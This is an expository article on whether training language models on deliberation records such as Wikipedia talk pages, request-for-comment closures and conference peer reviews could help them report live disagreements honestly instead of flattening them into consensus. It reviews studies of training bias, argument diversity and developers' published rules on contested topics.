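# Training language models on records of deliberation so that they report live disagreements honestly

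## What an honest account of a dispute contains, and where models fall short

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a piece of writing one fragment at a time. Companies build chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude on these models, and people ask them disputed questions, such as whether a drug works, how to read a clause in a constitution, or whether a tax is fair. Many such questions are live disagreements, meaning that informed people still hold opposed positions and give reasons for them. A model can describe the disagreement, or it can produce a flattened consensus, which is an answer that merges the opposed positions into one view or repeats the most common view as if nobody disputed it.

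Training models on deliberation records might help them give honest accounts of disputes more often. A deliberation record is a preserved exchange in which people argue toward a decision, together with the decision or the fact that they never reached one. Examples include Wikipedia talk pages, peer reviews of scientific papers, dissenting judicial opinions and the archives of standards bodies. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have carried out the whole procedure, from choosing the records to testing the trained model, so the evidence for it comes from studies of separate steps.

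### The record and the finished product

Each of these records accompanies a finished text that far more people read. Wikipedia editors argue on a talk page, and the reader sees the article. Referees object and authors reply, and the journal prints the accepted paper. Engineers argue over a draft on a mailing list for two years, and the resulting standard states a rule in one line. Courts are a partial exception because a judge who disagrees can publish a dissent next to the majority opinion, though only the majority opinion decides the case.

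A finished article, paper or standard records the outcome of a dispute but usually omits the options that lost and the reasons people gave for them. A sentence that took editors four months to agree on looks the same in the article as a sentence that nobody questioned. A model trained only on finished texts has little evidence for telling the two apart.

### What an honest account has to convey

Economists have argued for decades about how minimum wages affect employment. An honest account of that dispute must first state the question in terms the disputants would accept. "Does a ten percent rise reduce teenage employment within two years?" and "Are minimum wages good policy?" are different questions, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes answering different ones. The account must then give each position, with its reasons and evidence, in a form its holders would recognise as theirs.

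The account also has to identify who holds each position. A finding that most labour economists accept and a trade association's claim are both "views", and a reader needs to know which is which. Who holds a position affects its weight, meaning the prominence and credence the account gives it.

Writers most often leave out exactly what the sides disagree about. In the minimum wage dispute, both sides use much the same employment statistics but disagree mainly about which places to compare. Some economists compare counties on either side of a state border and find little job loss. Others object that the neighboring county is a poor comparison, and they find larger losses when they choose a different one. A reader who knows this can tell what sort of evidence might change either side's mind. The statement "Some economists find job losses and others do not" is true, but it doesn't include the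 information the reader needs to do that.

Last, the account has to include whether and how the matter closed. Closure is the act that ends a deliberation, such as a vote, an editor's summary, a judgment or a chair's ruling. It determines what happens next but may not resolve the disagreement, as when a court decides a case by five votes to four and the four judges in the minority have not changed their minds.

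A neutral tone does not ensure that an answer covers the legitimate viewpoints in a dispute. *Coordinates of Capability* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a review of ways to evaluate models, cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that scored models on how many legitimate viewpoints their answers covered. Models that sounded more politically neutral tended to cover somewhat fewer, a moderate negative correlation. Coverage, the share of the positions people hold that an answer includes, is not enough by itself either, because a model can raise it by inventing positions. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs it with validity, the share of the answer's positions that people do hold.

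### Three kinds of question

How much weight each position should get depends on what sort of question it is.

Some settled questions still have vocal dissenters. Human emissions are warming the climate, for example, but some people, a few with scientific credentials, deny it. An honest account gives the settled answer and can report what the dissenters argue, but presenting the two positions as equals would be false balance.

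The minimum wage question is a different kind of dispute, in which experts disagree about facts. It has a true answer that better evidence could reveal, but specialists do not agree on what it is. The account should present the competing findings and acknowledge the uncertainty, without treating them all as equally strong.

Some disputes are about values. Two people can agree on every statistic from the countries that allow doctors to help dying patients end their lives and still disagree about the law, because one puts the patient's own choice first and the other puts first the protection of patients who might feel pressed to choose death. More data would not settle the disagreement, because there is no evidence by which to rank the two values, though an account can still include checks of each side's factual claims.

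Real questions often mix factual disputes with value judgments. "Should the minimum wage rise?" involves both the economists' factual dispute and a judgment about how to trade some people's jobs against other people's pay, and a good account separates the two. People can also disagree about how to classify a question. Dissenters on a settled question, for example, nearly always say that it is still live, and a model needs some basis for deciding whether they are right. Deliberation records are of interest partly because they often show which objections people raised and whether anyone answered them.

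### Why training may favour the commonest answer

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage may push toward the commonest answer for a reason of its own.

In pretraining, the model learns from an enormous amount of text to predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. It learns how often people write something, which is different from how many people believe it or how good their reasons are. If ninety out of a hundred texts answer a question the same way, the model gives that answer most of the probability, and someone who asks once will most likely see it.

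The developer next fine-tunes the model on example conversations, training it to imitate replies that the developer has written or selected. Each prompt typically comes with a single good reply, so the examples seldom show that a different reply would also have been acceptable.

The third stage is reinforcement learning from human preferences. People compare two replies and pick the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their picks, and the developer adjusts the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. A common shortcut, direct preference optimisation, trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises research on typicality bias, which is annotators' tendency to prefer replies that were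 already likely under the pretrained model, even when both replies are equally correct.

A little arithmetic shows what such a bias can do. Write $\pi_0(y)$ for the probability of reply $y$ before this stage, $r(y)$ for its reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The model that best trades reward against penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

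Suppose that annotators think three answers equally good on the merits but add a small bonus for familiarity, $\alpha \log \pi_0(y)$. Training then makes each answer's probability proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/\beta}$. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, this squares the old probabilities and rescales them, so the familiarity bonus alone moves answers from 60%, 30% and 10% to about 78%, 20% and 2%.

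Researchers disagree about which training stage causes most of the loss of variety in models' answers. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu that attributes the loss to preference optimisation and finds that fine-tuning preserves variety. After the full training, between 40 and 79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, drew answers that all meant the same thing. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) describes other work that found much of the loss occurs during fine-tuning, and *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* notes that the stage varies between model families. *The One-Word Census* (2026), which compared one-word answers from 105 models, also places the shift earlier than Liu does, though on a different measure.

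*Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) distinguishes deep biases, where a model's most common answer stays the same when the question is framed differently, from shallow ones, where it changes. "Monarch" remains the top answer to a request for a random popular butterfly, whatever the framing. When the request is for a random number, 42 is a common answer, but its share falls to 13% if the number is for something like a raffle ticket. In Olmo-3-7B, a small model whose developers released versions from every stage of training, most of the deep bias was already present after pretraining, and the shallow bias grew in the later stages. These examples are far from contested questions, but if the same pattern holds for opinions, changing only the last stage of training would leave much of the problem in place.

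Convergence is not always bad, and it does not always happen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models, on some data, are more varied than the people they are compared with. And many TruthfulQA questions have one right answer, so a model that always gives it is doing well. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather makes a broader version of this point in *Consensus machines*, a November 2025 essay in Skeptical Science. In his experience, even Grok, whose developer had tried to shift its politics, was surprisingly consistent in giving accurate answers on climate change, vaccines and evolution. He hopes that chatbots will bring expertise back to the centre of public debate. But he also concedes that a model's "consensus" is the answer its data and training have made most likely, not a vote of experts. That answer matches the expert consensus on climate,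 but no such consensus exists on the minimum wage.

Most of these studies also don't directly measure whether a model gives an honest account of a dispute. They ask it the same question many times and count the different answers. A model could score low for variety because it gives the same excellent description of a three-way dispute every time. Another could score well by giving three people different one-sided replies, which would mislead all of them.

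### The Argument Collapse study

The most detailed comparison of models with human writers on contested questions is *Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, June 2026). It uses 1,039 human essays from 195 debates in Room for Debate, a New York Times feature that ran until 2018 and printed short essays by invited contributors, and 448 from 61 Boston Review forums, where writers reply to a lead essay at greater length. Five models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax M2.7) wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions. In one condition, a model received only the question. In another, it had to produce a set of essays as different from one another as possible. In a third, it received a sketch of one human contributor, including that person's main argument, and wrote from their point of view.

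Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, extracted the main argument and the supporting arguments of each essay and rated how much each pair within a debate overlapped. It agreed with each of two human checkers on 93 of 100 pairs about whether the two main arguments overlapped substantially, which is the distinction that matters for the results.

An argument counts as unique if nothing else in its group substantially overlaps with it. Since larger groups offer more chances of a match, Kim and colleagues compare groups at a common sample size $m$. Take a group of $n$ arguments in which argument $i$ has $d_i$ matches. If one draws argument $i$ and $m-1$ others at random, the chance that none of the others matches it is

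$$p_i=\prod_{k=1}^{m-1}\frac{n-d_i-k}{n-k},$$

and the unique rate is the average of $p_i$ over the whole group. With nine essays, a sample of five and two matches, $p_i$ is 6/8 × 5/7 × 4/6 × 3/5, or about 21%.

| Share of arguments or essays | Human writers | Models given only the question | Models asked for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique main arguments, New York Times | 65.3% | 3.4% | 45 to 82%, within one model's set |
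| Unique main arguments, Boston Review | 78.6% | 18.4% | |
| Unique supporting arguments, same main argument | 41.0% | 9.1% | 22.9% |
| Essays taking a strong stance on yes-or-no questions | 76.1% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

One debate was about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness. All five models generated the argument that people should keep up basic hygiene but give up the neurotic pursuit of sterility. Two of the nine human writers argued something similar. Among the other seven, one wrote about religious purification and another argued that standards of hygiene are relative to culture. The models' repeated arguments were usually sensible, and in the New York Times debates 77% of them overlapped with a human contributor's argument.

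Asking for variety helped somewhat. A typical model then recovered 50 to 55% of the distinct human main arguments, and the five models pooled recovered 73.9%. Together they found 98.1% of the arguments that several people had made and 67.8% of those that only one person had made. The models also added many arguments that no contributor had made. Depending on the model, only 47.6 to 60.3% of the main arguments in these sets matched a human one. In a report of a dispute, adding such arguments may be worse than omitting real ones, since a reader has no way of knowing that nobody holds the added positions.

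Supporting arguments also narrowed, even among essays that defended the same main argument, although only 16 debates had enough such essays to compare. Human writers tended to cite a named case, such as the flood defences that failed in Hurricane Sandy, while the models used general principles and phrases like "research indicates". Kim and colleagues also report that model essays moved sooner from support to proposals. That finding is less reliable because the automatic labels for each paragraph's function matched the human labels only about half the time.

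The contrast between 65.3% and 3.4% is real but probably somewhat inflated. For the models given only the question, the comparison uses one representative argument per model, drawn from repeated samples, so it leaves out any variety within each model. Editors picked the human contributors, and presumably did not pick them to repeat one another. Memorised debates do not seem to explain the result. In six Boston Review forums from May 2025 to February 2026, some too recent for the models to have trained on, 84.0% of human main arguments were unique, compared with 35.6% of the models'.

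Kim and colleagues then tested whether the tools that developers use to score writing reward this sameness. They used six automatic evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences and several language models acting as judges. All six rated essays with a shared argument higher than essays with a unique one, though one comparison was not statistically significant. Where a human and a model had made the same main argument, five of the six rated the model's essay higher, and the two reward models trained on human preferences did so in every debate. No people judged the essays, so this is evidence about the scoring tools and only indirectly about readers. But reward models steer the last stage of training, and one that marks down rare arguments would teach a language model to avoid them.

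The study cannot establish how well models report a dispute. It tested essays that argue a case, and someone arguing a case has no duty to present the opposing ones. A model that writes the same essay on cleanliness every time might still give a decent answer if asked who disagrees about cleanliness and why. The request for variety comes closer to that task, and it is a reason for concern that half of the human arguments were missing from the results, but writing nine essays is still different from describing nine positions. It is also unclear whether an honest account should include every argument that a single contributor made. The debates end without a decision, so they cannot test whether a model can report that a dispute has closed. Other tests measure the range of views in an answer more directly; *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) lists two, Overton-Bench and PluralEval.

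### What developers ask of their models

On paper, developers want something close to an honest account of a dispute. In the October 2025 version of its published rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells its models to answer factual questions from reliable evidence, emphasizing the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally give the context and take no stance, but it should plainly call fundamental violations of human rights wrong. Where a topic has several sides, it should describe the significant views fairly, give the strongest arguments for each and "allocate attention proportionately to their level of acceptance and evidential support". Where there is no valid opposing view, it should avoid false neutrality. For example, it should answer yes when asked whether tall people should be allowed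 to play sports.

These rules follow the three kinds of question fairly well. The phrase about attention is less clear because it doesn't specify whether acceptance or evidence should count for more when the two differ, as they can when a popular view is badly supported or when only a few specialists hold a well-supported one. In a comment on the LessWrong post *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a reader called the approach in an earlier text of the Spec "well-intentioned but crude" and wanted models to pay attention to the difference between facts and values instead of just presenting both sides.

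OpenAI's example answer on whether to raise taxes on the wealthy partly supports the reader's view. It gives revenue and fairness as arguments for, and lost investment and capital flight as arguments against, then concludes that the decision means balancing revenue and economic effects against values such as fairness. The answer is polite and even-handed, and it identifies fairness as a value. But it does not mention that the effect on investment is a factual matter which economists study, and it attributes the arguments only to "proponents" and "opponents". The examples in the Spec are short by design, so this is limited evidence, but OpenAI marks the answer as compliant.

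OpenAI has since revised the document twice. Its *Model Release Notes* list no change to the rules on contested topics, though the August 2026 revision clarifies how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. Objectivity is also only a default. Users and the companies that build on the models can override it, but only by explicit instruction, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A company may therefore have its chatbot argue one side of affirmative action, and its users may not know that it has been instructed to do so.

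Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, covers similar ground. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people on both sides of deep divides. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and generally not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This reticence applies where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even to people who will not like it.

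OpenAI describes the Spec as partly a target, so its models may not fully follow such rules yet. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested OpenAI's models against the whole document and found that compliance rose from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and was 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. Their test covers everything from tone to bomb-making, with 596 prompts for 225 clauses, an average of fewer than three per clause. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously. An overall score of 87% is also compatible with almost any level of performance on live disagreements.

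## Using Wikipedia talk pages

Every Wikipedia article has a talk page, where volunteer editors argue about what the article should say. Wikipedia keeps these arguments public, along with every past version of the article, so readers can see what editors disputed and what then happened to the text. The disputes cover many of the subjects people ask chatbots about, though a fair number concern article titles, spelling or Wikipedia's own rules.

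### A dispute over one sentence

In October 2010, the Wikipedia article "Climate change denial" defined its subject as "attempts to downplay" global warming, especially for financial or other sectional interests. An editor, DGaw, thought this stated people's motives as fact, and changed the sentence to describe "those said to be downplaying" the problem. A few hours later another editor, Dmcq, restored the earlier wording. *I Beg to Differ* (De Kock and Vlachos, 2021) reproduces the exchange.

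Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, editors presume that an edit has consensus until somebody disputes or reverts it. They should then look for a compromise wording and, if that fails, open a discussion on the talk page. On one talk page, DGaw wrote that the article should attribute the accusation to the people who use the term. Dmcq answered that the words "has been associated with" in the following sentence already did so. In a larger dispute between other editors on the same page, one had renamed the article "Criticism of Climate Change" because the old title seemed unfair, and another had replied that neutrality does not require Wikipedia to make fringe claims look more credible than they are.

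Editors who still can't agree can ask outsiders for help. A neutral editor will give a non-binding third opinion, but only when exactly two people disagree, so this thread wouldn't have qualified. Posting on one of Wikipedia's noticeboards brings in more people. At the dispute resolution noticeboard, a volunteer moderator mediates by suggesting compromises. Wikipedia once had a more formal Mediation Committee, but a 2024 copy of the policy doesn't list it. Administrators enforce the rules on conduct, and the Arbitration Committee is Wikipedia's highest court, but neither will decide what an article should say.

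At any point in this process an editor can open a request for comment. *Systems for Collective Human Curation of Online Discussion* (Zhang, 2019) describes the procedure. The editor writes a neutral question on the talk page and adds a tag. A program called Legobot then lists the question publicly and notifies a random selection of editors, including some who have volunteered to comment on such requests. People discuss the question, and in about half of the requests they also write "support" or "oppose" in a separate polling section. After 30 days Legobot removes the tag, unless someone has extended the discussion. An editor who took no part may then read the whole thread and declare the outcome in a closing summary.

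### What a closing summary records

Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the person who closes a discussion is supposed to judge the quality of the arguments in light of Wikipedia's rules, not count votes. A position backed by a reason based on those rules gets more weight than a bare "oppose". Suppose nine editors want to delete a sentence and three want to keep it, but only the three cite good sources. The closer may find a consensus to keep it. A model that inferred from this finding that most editors wanted to keep the sentence would be wrong.

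Practice is a little looser than the policy. Zhang and her co-authors interviewed ten frequent closers. Six said that these discussions are not votes, but two thought the majority still mattered, and one of them said of voting, "It kind of is in a sense".

A closing summary records one editor's judgment of the outcome under Wikipedia's rules. It need not record how many people held each view or whether the losing side was persuaded, and it does not establish which side was factually right. Under Wikipedia's advice on closing discussions, closers have some discretion over what to emphasise and how much weight to give particular arguments, but they should not decide by their own opinion of the question.

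Summaries are often very short too. Zhang reports that seven experienced closers each averaged between 26 and 110 words per summary. The editor who averaged 26 words was closing discussions of about 42 comments on average, which left little room for the participants' reasons. A developer who wants a model to learn the structure of a dispute will need the thread as well as the summary.

When a discussion ends without agreement, editors commonly keep what the article said before, although they often remove disputed material about a living person. Either way, the article reads just as it would if one side had won, so a developer who treated the surviving text as the winning position would record many unresolved disputes as settled.

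People can also challenge closures. Two editors maintain a list of reviewed closures, which includes 80 from between 2011 and mid-2017. The original decision stood in 40% of these cases, and editors withdrew, overturned, reverted or reopened another 25%. People mostly challenge contentious decisions, so these figures are weak evidence about ordinary closures. They still suggest that developers should check what happened after a summary before using it as a label.

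### Requests for comment that nobody closed

Jane Im, then a graduate student at the University of Michigan, led the main study of how these requests end. The dataset, which Im (2018), in *rfc.sql*, released publicly, has 7,316 requests from the English Wikipedia between 2011 and 2017. Zhang, a co-author, gives a full account of the results in her thesis. The researchers could classify 7,087 of the requests:

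| How the request ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An uninvolved editor wrote a closing summary | 4,086 | 57.65% |
| An editor removed the tag without a summary | 672 | 9.48% |
| Nobody closed it and Legobot removed the tag | 2,329 | 32.86% |

Of the requests, 42% never received a formal closure, and a third went stale. To find out why, the researchers read 40 unclosed requests and interviewed the ten closers. In 14 of the 40, participants complained about the person who opened the request, for instance because the question was vague or slanted. Excessive bickering spoiled four, and in another four the answer was so obvious that a summary seemed unnecessary. The other 18 contained no stated reason, and the researchers suspected that outsiders had not been interested.

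The interviews add reasons for leaving discussions unclosed that would not appear in a thread. Six closers said that they or others might lack the knowledge to close a discussion on a technical subject, and six described discussions too complicated to make sense of. Three left the most heated discussions to editors with more authority. One had closed a dispute between two large factions, and people later cited this as a reason to deny the closer a role on the site. In MIT News' *Why some Wikipedia disputes go unresolved*, Zhang describes a shortage of people willing to close the longer and more consequential discussions.

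If a developer keeps only disputes with a closing summary, because those have a clear label, the collection will probably contain too few of the long and bitter disputes that closers avoid. Those are likely to include some of the live disagreements that a model most needs to learn to describe. Adding every stale request would not fix this, because some are badly worded questions or questions that everybody had already answered the same way. In two of the four obvious cases, Legobot had removed the tag, so the researchers' method would have counted them as stale. A person or a fairly good model has to read each thread to tell whether a stale request is a live disagreement.

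### WikiDisputes

Researchers have built two collections of labeled talk-page disputes. The larger, De Kock and Vlachos's WikiDisputes, contains 7,425 disputes and 99,907 messages. They started from the tags editors use to warn readers that an article's accuracy or neutrality is disputed, and matched each tag to the nearest talk-page conversation involving the editor who placed it. They kept conversations of 5 to 50 messages. When they checked 100 of the matches by hand, 88 were real disagreements.

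The tag may be the most useful label in the collection because it marks what editors argued over, sometimes down to the phrase, information that the finished wording doesn't show.

De Kock and Vlachos studied another label, whether the editors took the dispute to mediation. They found 201 disputes that went to mediation and trained several models to predict which disputes would. They scored each model by the area under its precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and was 0.12 for random guessing. A model based only on toxic language scored 0.14. A neural network that processed the conversation message by message scored 0.37, and 0.40 when it was also given edit summaries, the short explanations that editors attach to their changes. These scores are modest, but they suggest that rudeness alone is a poor predictor of whether a discussion will fail.

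The word "you" and citations of Wikipedia policy were more common in disputes that went to mediation, while hedged language was more common in those that did not. The finding about policy citations is awkward because closers give the most weight to arguments from policy. De Kock and Vlachos suggest that quoting rules at people can signal an unwillingness to compromise, which may be true even when the rule supports the person quoting it.

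A model could learn from the mediation label that talking had not settled a dispute, but not which side had the better case. The label is also a noisy measure of whether a discussion was constructive. Some editors don't know that mediation exists, or give up before asking for it. When De Kock and Vlachos judged 35 conversations themselves, they agreed with the label on only 25.

### The dispute-tactics study

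De Kock, Stafford and Vlachos (2022), in *How to disagree well*, studied 213 of these disputes, about half of which had gone to mediation. They had a professional annotator label the purpose of each of the 3,865 messages. The labels for rebuttals extend a seven-level ranking by the essayist Paul Graham, and run from name-calling at level 0 to refuting the opponent's central point at level 7. The other labels cover attempts to reach an understanding. A message could have several labels.

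The study did not train a model to report disputes. The last column of the table is a proposal for how each group of labels might help with that.

| Labels | What a model might learn from them |
|---|---|
| Counterargument, refutation, refuting the central point | Which objections received an answer, and how direct it was |
| Stating a stance, repeating an argument | Ten repetitions of a claim are still one reason |
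| Name-calling, attacks on credibility, derailing, policing the discussion | Which parts of a thread are about people or procedure and can stay out of an account of the dispute |
| Giving context, asking questions, clarifying, coordinating edits | What the editors are disputing, and which change to the article they have in mind |
| Suggesting a compromise, conceding | Whether anybody moved, and where an odd piece of wording came from |
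| Bailing out, saying "I don't know" | Somebody leaving is different from somebody agreeing |

Disputes with higher average levels of rebuttal were less likely to end in mediation, but the correlation was weak, at about −0.2. The annotator found only 65 cases of name-calling, compared with 575 attacks on the credibility of a person or an argument. Attacks on credibility appeared alongside a counterargument in 119 messages, more often than they appeared alone. In one thread about whether Tamils are a stateless nation, an editor asked an opponent "are you insane?" and in the same message argued that nobody in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu wants a separate country. A filter that deleted abusive messages would have removed that argument too.

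Personal attacks did not always ruin a discussion either. The researchers counted a dispute as recovered if someone later offered at least a counterargument and the attacks stopped. About half of the disputes with attacks recovered, with rates of 59% for those that stayed out of mediation and 44% for those that went to it.

De Kock and colleagues also trained models to apply the labels automatically, which would be necessary for large-scale use. Their best model identified none of the 44 refutations in the test data and often labelled them counterarguments. This failure matters for an honest account because the difference is roughly between answering an objection and raising another one. Current language models are far stronger than the small ones used in 2022 and might well identify refutations, but someone would have to test them. One person assigned most of the labels, so it is also unclear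 how often a second reader would identify the same refutations.

### Testing models on the neutrality rules

It may be easier to give a model Wikipedia's written rules on neutral point of view than to train it on thousands of arguments. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested whether this works for the rules on biased language.

The study used pairs of sentences from Wikipedia's edit history, each containing a biased sentence and an editor's rewrite meant to make it neutral. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mistral-Medium had to classify sentences as biased or neutral. Some prompts gave a minimal definition of neutrality, others gave Wikipedia's own principles, and a third set added detail about the kinds of bias in the data. Half of the prompts also included ten examples of editors' decisions on the same topic.

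The models' labels matched the editors' judgments 58% of the time overall, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4 did best, at about 63%, when prompted with Wikipedia's principles and no examples, but no model did significantly better with one prompt than with another. GPT-3.5 labeled far too many sentences biased, while Mistral-Medium labeled too many neutral.

In one case, GPT-4 wrongly marked a sentence as biased for saying that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. Its reason was that "hypocrite" is an opinion, but the sentence only reported what the advertisement had said. Accounts of disagreements consist largely of such sentences, so a model that confuses reporting an opinion with holding it would have trouble writing them.

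GPT-4 was better at rewriting biased sentences than at spotting them. It removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia editors had removed, but the editors had removed only 37% of the words it cut. Even so, 147 people recruited online preferred its versions to the editors' for neutrality in about 70% of choices. These people were not Wikipedia editors, and the model had often improved the grammar as well. Training a model on preferences like these would probably move it toward what pleases readers and away from what editors decide.

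But the editors' decisions are not a perfect standard. One sentence said that a herbal medicine clinic "can treat" certain conditions. The editor's supposedly neutral version changed this to "treats", while one of GPT-4's versions used "claims to treat", which seems better. Each pair reflects a single editor's judgment, and the models saw it without the rest of the article. The task is also hard for people, who picked out the biased word only 37% of the time in an earlier study that Ashkinaze and colleagues cite.

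The experiment shows that stated principles were not enough for these three models to reproduce editors' judgments on particular edits, but it does not show that talk pages would supply what was missing. Ten worked examples made no significant difference, although that is a much weaker intervention than training. The researchers suggest trying both training on editors' decisions and letting a model consult the talk page. They did not test whether models give competing views the right weight, which is the part of the neutrality policy closest to reporting a live disagreement.

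The models are also old. The study first appeared in 2024 and used a version of ChatGPT from 2022, as Bayer and Bri (2026) point out in *LLMs and NPOV, 20 years of user blocks, Esperanto and Volapük Wikipedias*. No repeat with current models seems to have appeared by December 2026. Today's models might agree with editors much more often, so it would be unwise to cite the 63% figure for them until someone runs the test again.

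### Who argues, and who gives up

The requests for comment in Zhang's data drew 14,815 participants, and the median participant had made 1,257 edits to Wikipedia. The 759 closers had made a median of 17,556 edits. Most closers had closed only one request, but one account had closed 352. A model trained on closing summaries would therefore learn a good deal from the habits of a few people.

None of this shows what the editors know about the subject. Most use pseudonyms, and a support vote from a labour economist looks the same as one from somebody who has read one newspaper article. The split among editors is therefore a poor substitute for the split among informed people. A developer who wants to know how much weight a position deserves would do better to look at the sources editors cite for it.

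A small group can also control the outcome. Bayer and Bri's newsletter includes a study by Viktorija Car and Dijana Šobota of the Croatian Wikipedia, where right-wing administrators used the rules on neutrality and verifiability to suppress dissent. Records from that period could look orderly and well supported by policy. Organised editing campaigns raise a similar concern.

An editor can win a dispute through persistence, without conspiring with anyone. In one of the disputes that de Kock and colleagues labelled, two editors argued over whether the article on fenugreek should call it "a herb" or "an herb". One cited a policy of keeping the variety of English that the article first used, and offered to wait a few weeks for other opinions. The other called the argument a waste of time. Nobody else joined in, so the first editor made the change. The policy may well have supported it, but we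 can't tell from the thread whether anyone was persuaded. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, silence from people who have already argued their case does not always mean consent.

None of these studies measured who gives up or why. One closer told Zhang's team that when a participant replies to everyone who disagrees, the others may have "grown tired of repeating themselves". If people with less time or less tolerance for conflict leave sooner, their arguments will be missing from the later part of the thread, and a model that learns from how threads end may come to treat an editor's persistence as evidence that the editor is right.

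Finally, a thread may make little sense without the version of the article that the editors were looking at. When Dmcq reverted the sentence about climate change denial, Dmcq wrote in the edit summary that "two lots of infuding are not needed". DGaw asked on the talk page what "infuding" was, and Dmcq no longer knew what the intended word was. The talk page alone doesn't show where the word came from, or which sentence "the first sentence" was. Each message given to a model needs to come with the article text at that moment and the edits made around it, all clearly labeled. When De Kock and Vlachos mixed edit summaries into the conversations without marking them, their model's score fell from 0.40 to 0.33, which was worse than leaving the summaries out.

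## Using peer reviews and authors' replies

In peer review, a conference or journal sends a submitted paper to several specialists, and each writes a report before discussing the paper with the others. Their first opinions are therefore fairly independent, unlike those on a talk page, where people who join an argument have usually read what the others wrote. The later record can show which reviewers changed their minds after the authors replied.

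### What the record holds

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, is one of the few venues that publish the whole review process, including the reviews of rejected papers. It posts these records on the website OpenReview, under a licence that allows reuse with credit. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical record. Three to five reviewers each write a summary, strengths, weaknesses and questions. They score the paper's soundness, presentation and contribution, give it an overall rating, and state how confident they are. The authors reply, and the reviewers can respond and change their ratings. An area chair, the researcher who oversees the discussion, then writes a meta-review explaining the decision to accept or reject.

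Peer reviews include a confidence score, which talk pages lack. At NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, the 2021 scale ran from 1, for an educated guess, to 5, for a reviewer who was absolutely certain and had checked the mathematics carefully. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the forms. Area chairs had to justify any decision that the reviews did not clearly support. They also had to mark whether they were sure of the decision or would accept a different one, but the conference kept that answer from authors and reviewers, so it is missing from the public record.

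Reviewers' changes of mind are also easy to miss, because OpenReview displays only the latest version of a review. When a reviewer raises a rating from 3 to 6, the 3 is no longer shown. A developer who downloads only the displayed reviews will therefore see more agreement than there was at the start. Kargaran and colleagues saved the 2024 and 2025 ratings when ICLR first released them, compared them with the final ratings, and published the changes.

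### The Re² dataset

*Re²* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) contains 19,926 papers and 70,668 reviews from 24 conferences and 21 workshops held between 2017 and 2025. For 14,830 of the papers, it also has the authors' replies and the discussions that followed, 53,818 in all. It includes ratings, confidence scores, score changes, meta-reviews and decisions.

A few earlier datasets have more papers, but they may pair the reviews with a version that the authors revised after review. If the authors have added an experiment that a reviewer asked for, the reviewer's complaint no longer fits the paper. To avoid this, the Re² team looked up each conference's deadline and took the last version submitted before it.

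The team turned each exchange between the authors and a reviewer into a conversation, joining consecutive posts by the same side into one turn. They deleted the reminders that authors post when a reviewer has gone quiet. A developer would need to keep these for this task, because they help distinguish a reviewer who hadn't responded from one who was persuaded. The developer would also need to combine the conversations about each paper to show the whole dispute, since each conversation involves only one reviewer. The team used the data to train models to predict scores and decisions, write reviews and continue discussions, but not to describe who disagreed and why.

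In *RBTACT*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced more closely what happened to each objection. They matched 75,542 criticisms and questions from ICLR 2024 reviews to the passages in which the papers' authors answered them. GPT-5 then sorted the answers into five groups: the authors had made the change, had a specific plan to make it, promised vaguely to revise, defended the paper as it was, or deflected the point. Its labels matched human judgments 89% of the time. Labels like these could help a model distinguish criticisms the authors accepted from those they still disputed. But the researchers discarded criticisms for which they found no plausible answer, so the data can't show which objections the authors ignored.

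Wu and colleagues used the labels to train a model to write criticisms that lead to revisions and to avoid those that authors merely rebut. That makes sense for helping authors, but it would be nearly the opposite of what is needed for reporting live disagreements, because the account needs to include objections that the authors reject and the reviewer maintains.

### How often reviewers change their ratings

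Kargaran and colleagues compared 73,231 ratings before and after the authors' replies. In 2024, 81% stayed the same, 17% rose and 1% fell. In 2025, 75% stayed the same, 23% rose and 1% fell. The most common change was from 5 to 6, which moves a rating from just below the acceptance threshold to just above it.

The researchers sampled 4,000 papers to find out what was associated with a change in a reviewer's rating. They had a language model label the strategies in the authors' replies, then fitted a statistical model to the results. The best predictor was the reviewer's initial rating, since low ratings were more likely to rise. The second best was the other reviewers' average rating, which reviewers tended to move toward. The content of the reply seemed to matter less. Clarifications backed by evidence were associated with increased ratings and vague defences with unchanged ones, but the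 estimates for particular strategies varied a lot between runs.

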